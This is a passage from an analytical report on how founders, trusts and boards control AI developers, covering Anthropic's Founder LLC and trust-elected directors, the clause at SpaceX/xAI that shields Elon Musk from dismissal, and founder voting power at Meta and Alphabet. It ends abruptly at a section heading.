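The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their share of the votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund. This implies about 17 billion shares in total, of which the founders hold 1.7 billion, or about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of general votes. The charitable fund's shares have no votes, so Anthropic's executives cannot vote them in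 their own favor.

### Seven founders and one share

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote, however many Anthropic shares they own, and a majority decides how to cast the entire 50.1%. As one of seven, Dario Amodei is in a much weaker position than a founder who personally controls most of a company's votes.

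The other founders could in principle use the share to elect somebody else to his board seat, although only the board could dismiss him as chief executive. If his sister supported him, four of the remaining five would have to agree. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on the September draft, describes the seven as a close group that has stayed united since founding the company, so this is very unlikely for now.

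When the continuing founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% in favour. The Class F votes also split 70 to 30, and the merger passes. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to investors, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle disputes among themselves first. If the founders' own Class A shares count towards the split, they would still have some influence in a deadlock, because they hold about 22% of Class A.

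The board might try to weaken the founders by dismissing them from their jobs. According to the September draft, a founder could lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause", but dismissal without cause was not listed. If the board dismissed Amodei because it disagreed with him about safety or no longer trusted his judgement, he would apparently keep his vote in Founder LLC. However, Reuters summarised the rule in one sentence, and the LLC's agreement may contain conditions that change this outcome.

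Boards often let an unwanted chief executive resign, which spares both sides some embarrassment. At Anthropic, a founder who resigned would give up a seventh of the controlling vote but would keep it if the board removed them. The wording would therefore give Amodei good reason to refuse if the board asked him to resign.

Removal for cause would cost him the vote, so it matters who decides what counts as cause. If the board decides, four directors could take away both his job and his place in the founders' company. But contracts usually limit cause to serious misconduct, and a founder could challenge the finding in court. Losing one member would also leave six founders, and if they split three to three, the decision would pass to the Class A holders.

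The limit on selling shares is generous. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. Someone with 240 million shares could keep that say with fewer than five million. The founders can honour their 80% pledge without coming near the limit.

### The seventh director

According to the October filing, the Trust can generally elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. Most reports, including Stokel-Walker's, count four such directors out of seven. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, reports that the Trust elects three of the four directly. The Trust also nominates the fourth, the board's seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee,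 which the founders will probably control.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei is on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic qualifies as one because the Trust elects most of its directors. The Trust's power over the board therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to sit on a committee that limits the Trust.

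The other three directors are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one person the September draft did not name. Class A and Class F stockholders elect all three, so the founders can choose them whenever a majority of the founders agree. Before the listing, preferred stockholders chose Yasmin Razavi for one of these seats, so she could have opposed Dario Amodei without worrying about the founders' votes. The director in that seat now needs those votes to be re-elected.

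The table gives the vote count for dismissing Amodei, assuming that every sitting director attends and that the bylaws require a simple majority of those present.

| Who votes for dismissal | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust's three directors and the seventh director | 4 of 7 | Dismissed |
| The Trust's three, with the seventh director opposed or abstaining | 3 of 7 | He stays |
| The Trust's three, with the seventh seat empty | 3 of 6 | He stays |
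| The Trust's three and one stockholder-elected director, with the seventh opposed | 4 of 7 | Dismissed |

Fried and Reiter read the earlier charter as allowing the trustees to replace all four of their appointees with people willing to dismiss Amodei. Since the listing, the trustees can replace only three in this way. If the seventh director supports Amodei, the trustees need the committee's consent to appoint someone else, and Amodei's sister has a vote on the committee.

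A disagreement over the seat also helps Amodei. If the Trust nominates only people the committee rejects, the seat stays empty and the board can split three to three, which is not enough to dismiss him. If the chief executive kept his tie-breaking vote after the listing, he could also decide other evenly split votes while the seat is empty, such as whether to release a model.

The founders, however, cannot easily remove a seventh director who turns against them. Their committee can block a removal, but it cannot carry one out unless the Trust agrees. Refusing to approve another term would not empty the seat either, because a Delaware director normally stays in office after the term expires until a successor is elected. Once appointed, the seventh director may be the most secure person on the board and the least dependent on either side.

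The dispute could extend to the nominating committee's membership. Boards usually appoint their committees, so four directors could replace Daniela Amodei on this one unless the charter reserves her place. The Trust's three directors would again need the seventh director's vote. If they already had it, they could dismiss Amodei directly and would have little need to change the committee.

The founders might also be able to raise the number of votes needed to dismiss the chief executive. With 50.1% of general votes, Founder LLC could try to adopt a bylaw requiring five of the seven directors, so the Trust's four appointees could not do it alone. The lawyers who drafted the listing charter had an obvious reason to prevent this, for example by forbidding bylaws that weaken the Class T directors. Even if they did not prevent it, the four directors could repeal the bylaw if the charter lets the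 board amend the bylaws.

A dismissal by four votes to three would be fragile. Amodei would remain a director, because only the stockholders who elect him can remove him without cause. If Delaware's ordinary rules applied, he could vote on his own reappointment, since a conflict of interest does not automatically bar a director from voting. If the seventh director then changed their mind, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI in 2023, four directors could reinstate Amodei.

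### Who can override the Trust

Before the listing, stockholders could override the Trust only with a very large majority, which in practice required the founders and outside investors to act together. Employees now have a formal role in the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can override the Trust.

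The employees vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic created for the listing. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The stock has no economic value and carries votes on only limited matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections, parts of the structure that Anthropic should not be able to change by an ordinary vote.

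Mowshowitz's summary gives no percentages for the override. The 75% and 85% thresholds in the earlier charter are a poor guide, because Anthropic wrote them before Class E and Class F existed. The founders' 61% of general votes is below both thresholds, which helps explain why they might need support from others. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from a variety of parties, which suggests that the override may need approvals beyond those of the founders and employees.

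If the founders want to reverse a dismissal, the procedure matters as much as the percentage. If the override works through a charter amendment, the four directors who had just dismissed Amodei could decline to propose one. If the founders and employees can instead change the trust agreement, or make the trustees give up the Class T share, they might not need the board's cooperation. They could then replace the Trust's directors with people who would reappoint him.

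Employees at OpenAI had no such vote in 2023 and could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, but they would also have a lawful way to help remove the body behind the dismissal. Their financial interest would also differ, because the Class E votes belong mostly to people who have promised large amounts of stock to charity. They will not keep the money from those shares, though the charities they support will receive less if the share price falls.

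It is hard to predict how the employees would vote. Those with the most shares to pledge probably joined early and know the founders well, which favours Amodei. But some may have joined because of Anthropic's promises about safety, and might side with the trustees in a dispute over a dangerous model.

The new arrangement weakens Fried and Reiter's argument that an investor override would stop the trustees from needlessly damaging the company. The people who can now override the Trust include the chief executive, whom the trustees may want to replace, and public investors apparently cannot start an override without the founders. The override still guards against reckless trustees, but it also protects the executives the trustees are supposed to oversee.

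### When the founders leave

Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which would require five of the seven to leave. The September draft counted founders "or their successors", so a founder's departure may not always lower the count. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and thinks their share will last well beyond when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world.

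Class E ends when Class F does. The Class A shares would then carry all the general votes, and public investors could elect three of the seven directors. The Trust would keep its right to elect the majority, because the Class T share does not expire. The only known alliance that can overrule the Trust would also end, though the charter or the trust agreement may give the override to somebody else at that point. Mowshowitz therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic after the founders have gone.

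The board would also become staggered, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. Large American companies have mostly replaced this arrangement with annual elections since 2000. KSL's report connects the staggered board with Anthropic's long-standing concern that powerful AI might fall into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands.

As long as the Trust elects four of the seven directors, staggering adds little protection, because a buyer who won every stockholder-elected seat would have only three votes. Staggering would matter much more if the Class T share disappeared as well. Stockholders would then presumably elect all seven directors, in groups of perhaps three, two and two, and a hostile buyer would need to win two annual elections to get a majority.

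Staggering could also make it harder for the Trust to replace its own directors. If the Class T directors belong to the staggered groups, Delaware law will allow their removal only for cause unless the charter preserves the trustees' right to remove them at will. Without such a clause, a trustee who wanted a new chief executive might have to wait for several directors' terms to end.

Anthropic's filing also covers the possibility of the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That is a weak safeguard by itself, because directors of a public benefit corporation have wide freedom in balancing their duties and the new holder would choose most of the board.

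### What the founders' control is for

Anthropic justifies the share structure by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The structure protects them from investors who might want faster returns. The company gives some evidence that it will pass up revenue, such as limiting access to its Mythos Preview model and not developing image and video generators. Limiting access to Mythos had an obvious safety reason. Not developing the generators is weaker evidence, because Anthropic wanted the computing power for other research and an ordinary company might have made the same choice.

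According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic also warned that the structure could discourage mergers and takeover offers and make it harder to remove directors. The Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have different interests from other stockholders, and their voting rights do not shrink if their financial stakes do. The company may make decisions that hurt its business even in the long term.

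The critical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argues that public stockholders have no say and must trust the founders to act in humanity's interest. This is nearly true for ordinary votes, but investors decide when the founders are deadlocked, and they will elect three directors if Class F ends. The listing also makes it easier for them to sue over how the directors balance their duties, since holding $2 million of stock is now enough to bring a suit, though such a suit remains hard to win.

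Many investors have accepted similar terms elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Unequal votes may not have caused the better returns, since founders of the most promising companies may have had more power to insist on them.

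Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the public benefit charter mainly as a defence against an offer that the directors could not otherwise refuse. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which carries the Associated Press report, quotes his comparison with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said Musk's price was so high that Twitter's directors had to accept it because of their duties to stockholders, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered other interests. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that a Delaware judge has since supported this view, ruling in 2026 that such companies need not seek the highest reasonable price when they sell themselves.

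At present the founders can vote down a merger whatever the directors think of the price, so the defence Gadinis describes will matter more after Class F ends. He also thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point, and the vote count supports him. The trustees can choose directors and give advice, but according to the filing, they have no authority over strategy or daily management.

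Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the Trust's independence. Only one of those first trustees still serves, so the founders' early choices matter less than they did. In late October 2026, one of the five places was empty. If the trustees decide by majority, the remaining four could tie and be unable to replace a director.

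The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026 and belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. The filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have. Stubbs adds scientific knowledge that the Trust lacked, but the other three trustees come from global health, national security and central banking. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees may be well qualified to notice that a chief executive is misleading the board, but less so to judge whether a model is safe to release.

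Frazier also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. As directors, they can bring a release to a vote of the full board, which can overrule Amodei on this as on any other decision. Overruling him would take four votes, as dismissing him would, so the seventh director could also cast the deciding vote on a release.

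In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discusses with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last when it seriously conflicts with profit. Tallarita studies unequal voting rights and companies that serve people besides their stockholders. The founders' share helps protect such a commitment from investors, because they cannot vote out the founders' three directors for losing money. But it does not hold the founders to the commitment if they decide Anthropic must release a risky model to keep up with a competitor. To stop the release, the Trust's three directors would then have to persuade the seventh director or one of the founders' directors.

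## SpaceX and xAI: a chief executive removable only by votes he controls

The board of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, cannot dismiss Elon Musk as chief executive on its own, even if every other director votes to do so. The company's charter also requires the approval of a class of stock that Musk controls. This rule has applied to SpaceX as a listed company since 15 June 2026, when it completed its stock market offering. At Anthropic, by contrast, four of the seven directors can dismiss the chief executive.

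Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) links SpaceX's acquisition of xAI to plans for data centres in orbit.

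SpaceX has no public benefit purpose either. Its *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the Texas equivalent of a Delaware charter, describes an ordinary for-profit company that may carry on any lawful business. It creates no body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model.

### The removal clause

Article VIII(D) of the charter provides that Musk, "if willing", shall serve as chairman and chief executive. Under the same article, as long as any Class B stock exists, removing him as chairman, chief executive or director takes a majority of the Class B votes, with the Class B holders voting separately, "in addition to any approval required by the Board of Directors".

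Removing Musk as chief executive seems to require both a board vote and a Class B vote, and he controls the Class B vote. SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2026) let a majority of the board remove any officer, subject to the charter's special rules for Musk. Press reports often leave out the board vote and say that only Class B holders can remove him. The clause on Musk doesn't mention his other job, chief technical officer, so the board could presumably take that title away by itself, though he would still be his replacement's boss.

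This is unusual even for a company with a controlling owner. Such an owner's protection against dismissal is normally the power to replace the board, so a dismissal is valid until the owner reverses it, and someone else runs the business in the meantime. OpenAI's directors won concessions in 2023 because Sam Altman needed their agreement to return. SpaceX's directors could not bargain this way, because Musk would remain in office unless the Class B holders voted to remove him.

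### Ten votes a share

The public buys SpaceX's Class A stock, which carries one vote per share, while Class B carries ten. The charter also allows a nonvoting Class C, but SpaceX had issued none when it listed.

Musk holds 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, according to *'It's crazy'* (Tully, 2026). If SpaceX had 100 shares, and Musk's 42 were all Class B (ten votes each) and the other 58 all Class A (one vote each), he would have 420 of the 478 votes, or 88%. The reported figure is lower because some of his shares are Class A and other people own some Class B.

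The prospectus that SpaceX published on 20 May 2026 gave a higher figure of 85.1% of the votes, based on Musk's holdings of 12.3% of Class A shares and 93.6% of Class B shares, according to investingLive (2026). At one vote per Class A share and ten per Class B share, those percentages imply about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares.

The same calculation gives Musk about half of all the shares, not 42%. The difference probably comes from restricted shares, which he can already vote but has not yet earned.

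The amended prospectus of 3 June put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks selling the stock took up their option on extra shares. The banks did so, according to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), leaving Musk with about 82.3%. The company sold about 639 million Class A shares at $135 each, mostly to buyers other than Musk, and raised some $86 billion.

Only Musk's share of Class B counts for the removal clause. Class B also elects at least 51% of the directors by itself, while Class A and Class B elect the rest together. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*, a Reuters report from May, describes a board of nine. Class B would therefore elect five directors, and Musk's 82.3% of the combined vote would decide the other four.

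### What the board can still do

SpaceX's directors keep most of a board's other powers. The bylaws put the chief executive under the board's control, and the board can prescribe his duties and change his pay. It could in principle require its approval before xAI releases a powerful model, or put another officer in charge of xAI. It can also reject an acquisition or a large contract. But if the directors left Musk with his title and almost no authority, he could argue that they had effectively removed him and needed a Class B vote to do so.

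Musk could quickly undo most of these decisions. The charter lets stockholders remove directors by written consent, with or without cause, so he could replace the other directors on the day they voted against him, and the new board could then reverse the vote. He would probably also know about the vote in advance, because directors must receive at least 24 hours' notice of a special meeting if notified by phone or email, and the board could not act without a meeting unless he consented.

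The directors could not protect themselves by adding seats, because Class B holders would still elect 51% of a larger board. They might issue preferred stock with many votes to a friendly investor, which could reduce Musk's share of the combined vote but not his majority of Class B.

The directors can still cause delay and embarrassment. A listed company has to disclose when directors leave, and a director whom Musk removed over the safety of a model could explain the dispute publicly. Some refusals are hard to reverse, for example when the other party to a deal loses patience. But SpaceX's charter gives up the company's claim to many business opportunities that its directors come across, so if the board held back a project at xAI, Musk might be able to pursue something similar at another of his companies.

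A possible merger with Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, is testing the board's power to refuse. In October 2026 SpaceX confirmed that its board had formed a special committee to evaluate the idea, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* identifies the committee's members as Roelof Botha, a longtime investor at Sequoia Capital, and Randy Glein, co-founder of the investment firm DFJ Growth. Tesla appointed three of its own directors to a separate committee.

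Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, describes all five as having no financial interest in the deal but long-standing ties to Musk. One person close to the talks said the committees could not let him force a decision through. Another expected Musk to decide who would hold the top jobs in the merged company, and said nobody was under any illusion about whose company it was. Musk complained that the talks were like kabuki theatre because he could not take part. On 3 December Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said there was no agreement yet and no guarantee of one, according to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*.

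SpaceX's committee is in a weaker position than Tesla's because Musk could replace its members if they refused his deal, although doing so would risk a lawsuit. He could not easily replace Tesla's committee by himself, because Tesla has only one class of stock and the directors who won re-election in December have three-year terms.

If SpaceX merged with Tesla and paid Tesla's stockholders in Class A shares, Musk's share of the combined vote would probably fall. He would still control the Class B vote, because the charter lets SpaceX issue new Class B shares only to him and to the relatives, trusts and other entities allowed to receive his.

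### Lawsuits, proposals and Texas law

Stockholders who cannot outvote Musk might try to sue or submit proposals for a vote. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and Texas has since passed laws that let listed companies restrict such lawsuits and proposals. The table lists SpaceX's main protections and whether its public stockholders could change them.

| Protection | Where it sits | Could public stockholders change it? |
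|---|---|---|
| Removal clause and Class B's right to elect directors | Charter | No, because a majority of Class B must agree |
| Texas incorporation | Charter and state law | No, because Musk can outvote them on a move |
| 3% ownership threshold for some lawsuits | Bylaws | No, because a change takes a majority of all votes or a board decision |
| Limits on stockholder proposals | Bylaws | No, for the same reason |
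| Choice of court, arbitration and ban on class actions | Bylaws | No, for the same reason, but a court could strike them down |
| Controlled-company status | Nasdaq rules | No, because it depends on Musk's share of the votes |

Stockholders other than Musk together have less than 18% of the votes. The board can amend the bylaws without their approval, but Musk elects the board.

The 3% threshold applies to derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Tully puts 3% of SpaceX at $45 billion or more and suggests that only Musk would own enough to sue. That slightly overstates the barrier, because stockholders can combine their holdings to reach 3%, though very large investors would have to act together. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* recounts that a Tesla stockholder with nine shares sued over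 Musk's 2018 pay package and won. An appeal later restored the package. Tesla also moved to Texas after that suit, and in May 2025 it announced the same 3% threshold (Tesla, 2025).

SpaceX requires nearly all other disputes with stockholders to be heard without a jury in the Texas Business Court, a state court. Stockholders must sue individually or on the company's behalf, not as a class. The bylaws send claims the Business Court cannot hear, including some securities claims that federal law reserves for federal courts, to arbitration in Houston. A court can review an arbitration award for legal errors and clearly wrong findings of fact, so Adam Moskowitz, a class action lawyer who called arbitration "a rigged fight", was wrong about SpaceX when he told Tully that it removes any chance of appeal. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* concludes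 that the arrangement reproduces most of federal litigation and mainly takes away the class action.

That is still a large loss for small investors, because class actions let people share a case that someone who has lost a few thousand dollars would rarely pay for alone. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* called the arrangement untested, expected court challenges, and thought SpaceX might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Under the bylaws, however, if stockholders bring more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait until the first is over.

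The limits on proposals are stricter still. According to the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, to make a proposal a stockholder must have held at least 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Stockholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so none of them could meet the second condition without asking Musk for his vote. Musk can propose business at the annual meeting without following the notice procedure that applies to others.

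SpaceX told investors that, as a controlled company, it intended to use the exemptions from Nasdaq's rules requiring a majority of independent directors on the board and independent pay and nominating committees. The exemptions would end if Musk's share of the votes for directors fell to half or less.

### Objections and the case for Musk

Investors objected before the listing. On 13 May 2026 the California public employees' pension fund, CalPERS, and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk and two other executives. They wrote that no company of SpaceX's size had ever come to the US markets with terms so favourable to management, and pointed out that Musk could be dismissed only if he voted against himself. They relied on press reports, but Tully found that the prospectus a week later contained every provision they had criticised.

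The second letter, the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), followed on 9 June. Officials from public funds in New York, California, Illinois and several other states signed it too. They asked for one vote per share or, failing that, a sunset that would end the extra votes within seven years unless each class of stock voted to keep them. They also wanted at least two thirds of the directors to be independent, an independent chair or a strong lead director, and no compulsory arbitration. (The letter has Musk's share of the votes rising to 88.4% after the offering, which conflicts with the 82.4% on the cover of the prospectus it cites.)

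SpaceX listed without making these changes. The charter and bylaws that took effect six days after the second letter include two classes of voting stock, the 3% threshold and the arbitration rules, and they set no time limit on the extra votes. Musk remained chairman and chief executive.

The case for these terms depends mainly on Musk's record. SpaceX's prospectus calls him "a driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success". Founders who cannot lose their jobs can also spend for years on projects that other investors might stop. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, mentions Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders, who used similar voting power to fund bets that took a decade to pay off. But Tian adds that such power has protected leaders who failed in many other cases. The Council accepts that founder-led companies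 can create a lot of value but objects that public investors would have no way to correct mistakes.

The success of the share sale is weak evidence that investors approved of the terms. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Standard that SpaceX would be such a large part of the market that most fund managers would find it very difficult not to buy. A manager who stayed out while the shares soared would look worse than competitors. Lipton told Mint that the company was closing off "every possible avenue for shareholders to have any influence at all".

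In July 2025, while arguing for more votes at Tesla, Musk said he wanted enough control to keep the company on a good course, but not so much that he couldn't be "thrown out if I go crazy". He said he needed the votes to feel comfortable developing AI there. SpaceX's charter gives him more control than that, because he can be removed as chief executive only by votes he controls. SpaceX now owns xAI, his main AI developer.

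In *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out*, Manesh (2026) expects the limits on shareholder proposals to spread and thinks they may last longer than the attention to Musk's votes suggests. The experts in The Standard's report worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would copy SpaceX when they went public. Anthropic's founders did take a majority of general votes in November, but not a veto over the chief executive's dismissal.

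### What would end Musk's control

Musk's extra votes do not expire on a set date or when his shareholding falls below a minimum. A Class B share becomes a Class A share if he converts it or, in most cases, if he transfers it to an outsider. He cannot sell any shares until June 2027 because he agreed with the banks to hold all of them for 366 days.

After that he could sell nearly all his shares and still be safe from dismissal. Each Class B share he sold would become Class A, so Class B would shrink along with his holding. On the May figures, he owned 93.6% of Class B and other people owned 6.4%. If they kept their shares, he would have a majority of the class until his holding fell to about the size of theirs. By then he could have sold 93% of his Class B shares and all his Class A shares. He would own roughly 3% of the company and have less than a fifth of the combined vote, but would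 still elect five of nine directors and decide on his own removal.

If Musk went below that point, control would pass to the other Class B holders, not the public, because the class keeps its rights as long as a single share exists. A few early insiders could then elect most of the board and decide whether he kept his job, unless they had converted their shares too.

Many transfers do not convert Class B shares. Musk can give them to relatives, to trusts and companies that meet the charter's conditions, and to charities where he or his family elects most of the board. The charter counts a former spouse as family, so shares transferred in a divorce could keep their ten votes each. He can also borrow against the shares and keep voting them, though they would normally convert if he defaulted and the lender seized them.

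The removal clause protects only Musk, so after his death the board could dismiss his successor by an ordinary majority. His Class B shares would keep their extra votes if they went to relatives or a qualifying trust. The heirs could then elect most of the directors, and through them choose the chief executive. If the heirs disagreed, the other Class B holders might cast the deciding votes.

The charter has no rule for incapacity. If Musk became too ill to work, the board could give his duties to another officer, but removing him would still take a Class B vote, and somebody would need authority to vote his shares. A relative could probably vote them without causing them to convert. If a court appointed an unrelated guardian, the shares might convert, because the charter defines a transfer to include a change in voting control by operation of law. The directors could also argue that a person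 who cannot express a wish is not "willing" to serve, but the charter does not define the word.

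## Meta, Alphabet and Thinking Machines Lab: founders who can outvote the board

Meta's directors can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he has enough votes to replace them and get the job back. This form of founder control is more common than the one at SpaceX, where Elon Musk's dismissal cannot take effect without his own votes.

### Meta: a dismissal the founder can reverse

Meta's Class A stock carries one vote per share and its Class B stock carries ten. Zuckerberg controlled 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He held 99.8% of Class B and almost no Class A, or about 13.5% of all shares.

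Meta's board has twelve members, including Zuckerberg, who chairs it. Under Delaware's default rules, seven votes would dismiss him as chief executive if everyone attended. But the board is not staggered (stockholders elect all twelve directors every year), so Zuckerberg could use his majority of the stockholder vote to replace his opponents with people who would reappoint him. Unless Meta's charter forbids stockholders to act by written consent, this would take only days.

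Until then, somebody else would run Meta. The directors could use those days to halt the release of a model or to explain publicly why they had acted. They could not realistically prevent Zuckerberg's return by issuing shares to dilute his votes. To reduce him to half of the votes, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion Class A shares, worth roughly $700 billion at its market value in mid-2026, and a court would look closely at its reason for issuing them.

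Meta classes the other eleven directors as independent under stock exchange rules. Those rules mainly cover jobs, family and business ties, so a director can meet them while depending on Zuckerberg for re-election. On 27 May 2026, John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won another year on the board even though stockholders withheld about 859 million votes from him, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). If Zuckerberg cast all his votes for Elkann, as the board recommended, the other stockholders withheld about 55% of theirs. Directors may also hope for a job at the company. Dina Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and is now an executive helping to run Meta's computing business.

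Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his holding and keep a majority of the votes, if the shares he sold became Class A, as high-vote shares usually do when an outsider buys them. He would then own about 9% of the company.

### Alphabet: controlling votes without the top job

At Alphabet, which owns Google, the founders hold a majority of the votes, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% as of 6 April 2026. Together they had 52.7% of the votes but only about 11% of the voting shares. Pichai had less than 1% of the votes.

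Alphabet has ten directors, seven of them independent. If all ten attend and the default rules apply, six votes are enough to dismiss Pichai, so the independent directors could dismiss him without either founder's vote. Pichai could not vote them out afterwards. Alphabet's board is therefore freer than Meta's to dismiss the chief executive, as long as Page and Brin accept the decision. If they both object, they can remove the directors, with or without cause, and elect others who will reinstate Pichai.

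Page and Brin could also use their votes against Pichai. If both wanted him gone and the directors wanted to keep him, they could replace enough directors to have him dismissed. Pichai is in a weaker position than Zuckerberg because he needs the founders' support.

Neither founder can do this alone. Removing a director takes a majority of all the votes, so Page would need almost half of the votes held by shareholders other than Brin and himself, and Brin would need slightly more than half. If the founders disagreed about Pichai, outside investors could decide the matter.

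The joint voting majority of Alphabet's founders should last, because the company pays its employees in Class C stock, which has no votes. Issuing more of it reduces the founders' share of the company but not their share of the votes. By April 2026, Class C made up 45% of all Alphabet shares.

DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, once tried to get a separate governance structure. Google bought the London company in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for more autonomy, and that one idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They reasoned that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group.

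DeepMind had a weak bargaining position because Google already owned it. Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, got its independent board as part of its sale to Unilever, when it could still refuse to sell. DeepMind's head now ultimately answers to Alphabet's chief executive and board, and through them to Page and Brin.

### What the other investors want

NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan asked both companies in 2026 to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. The boards opposed the proposals, which failed. The companies do not publish results by class of stock, so outsiders have to estimate how shareholders other than the founders voted. The last column excludes the founders' votes and assumes they cast all of them against each proposal, as the boards recommended.

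| Proposal | Company | Official support | Estimated support without the founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Meta | 26% | 85% |
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31% | 79% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | Meta | 10% | 33% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12% | 31% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | Meta | 7% | 21% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet | 4% | 9% |

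*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data company's analysis, gives a much higher estimate of Class A support for equal voting at Alphabet, 95.9%. It assumes that every Class B holder, not just Page and Brin, voted against the proposal, and it excludes all their votes. The analysis describes this method as conservative, but it gives the highest possible figure for Class A support, because if some Class B holders voted for the proposal or did not vote, more of the votes against it must have come from Class A. On either estimate, a large majority of outside investors want equal votes.

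Even a majority vote for the proposals would not have changed the voting structure, because they were only requests for the boards to act. Meta would also need a charter amendment, which Zuckerberg could block.

Illinois's state treasurer and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish future vote results by share class. About 64% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's supported this. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, pointed out in a supporting filing that Meta had not identified any material burden in publishing them. The board replied that its existing disclosures already let stockholders assess the results. This is mostly true at Meta, where one person holds nearly all of Class B, but the two estimates for Alphabet show how much such assessments can depend on their assumptions.

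The votes on AI suggest that equal voting rights would not necessarily make either company more cautious. Most outside votes went against each of the four AI proposals in the table, so the proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. But this is weak evidence of what investors would do in an emergency. They may have thought another report would be useless and still want to replace a chief executive who released a dangerous model.

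### Extra votes inside the boardroom

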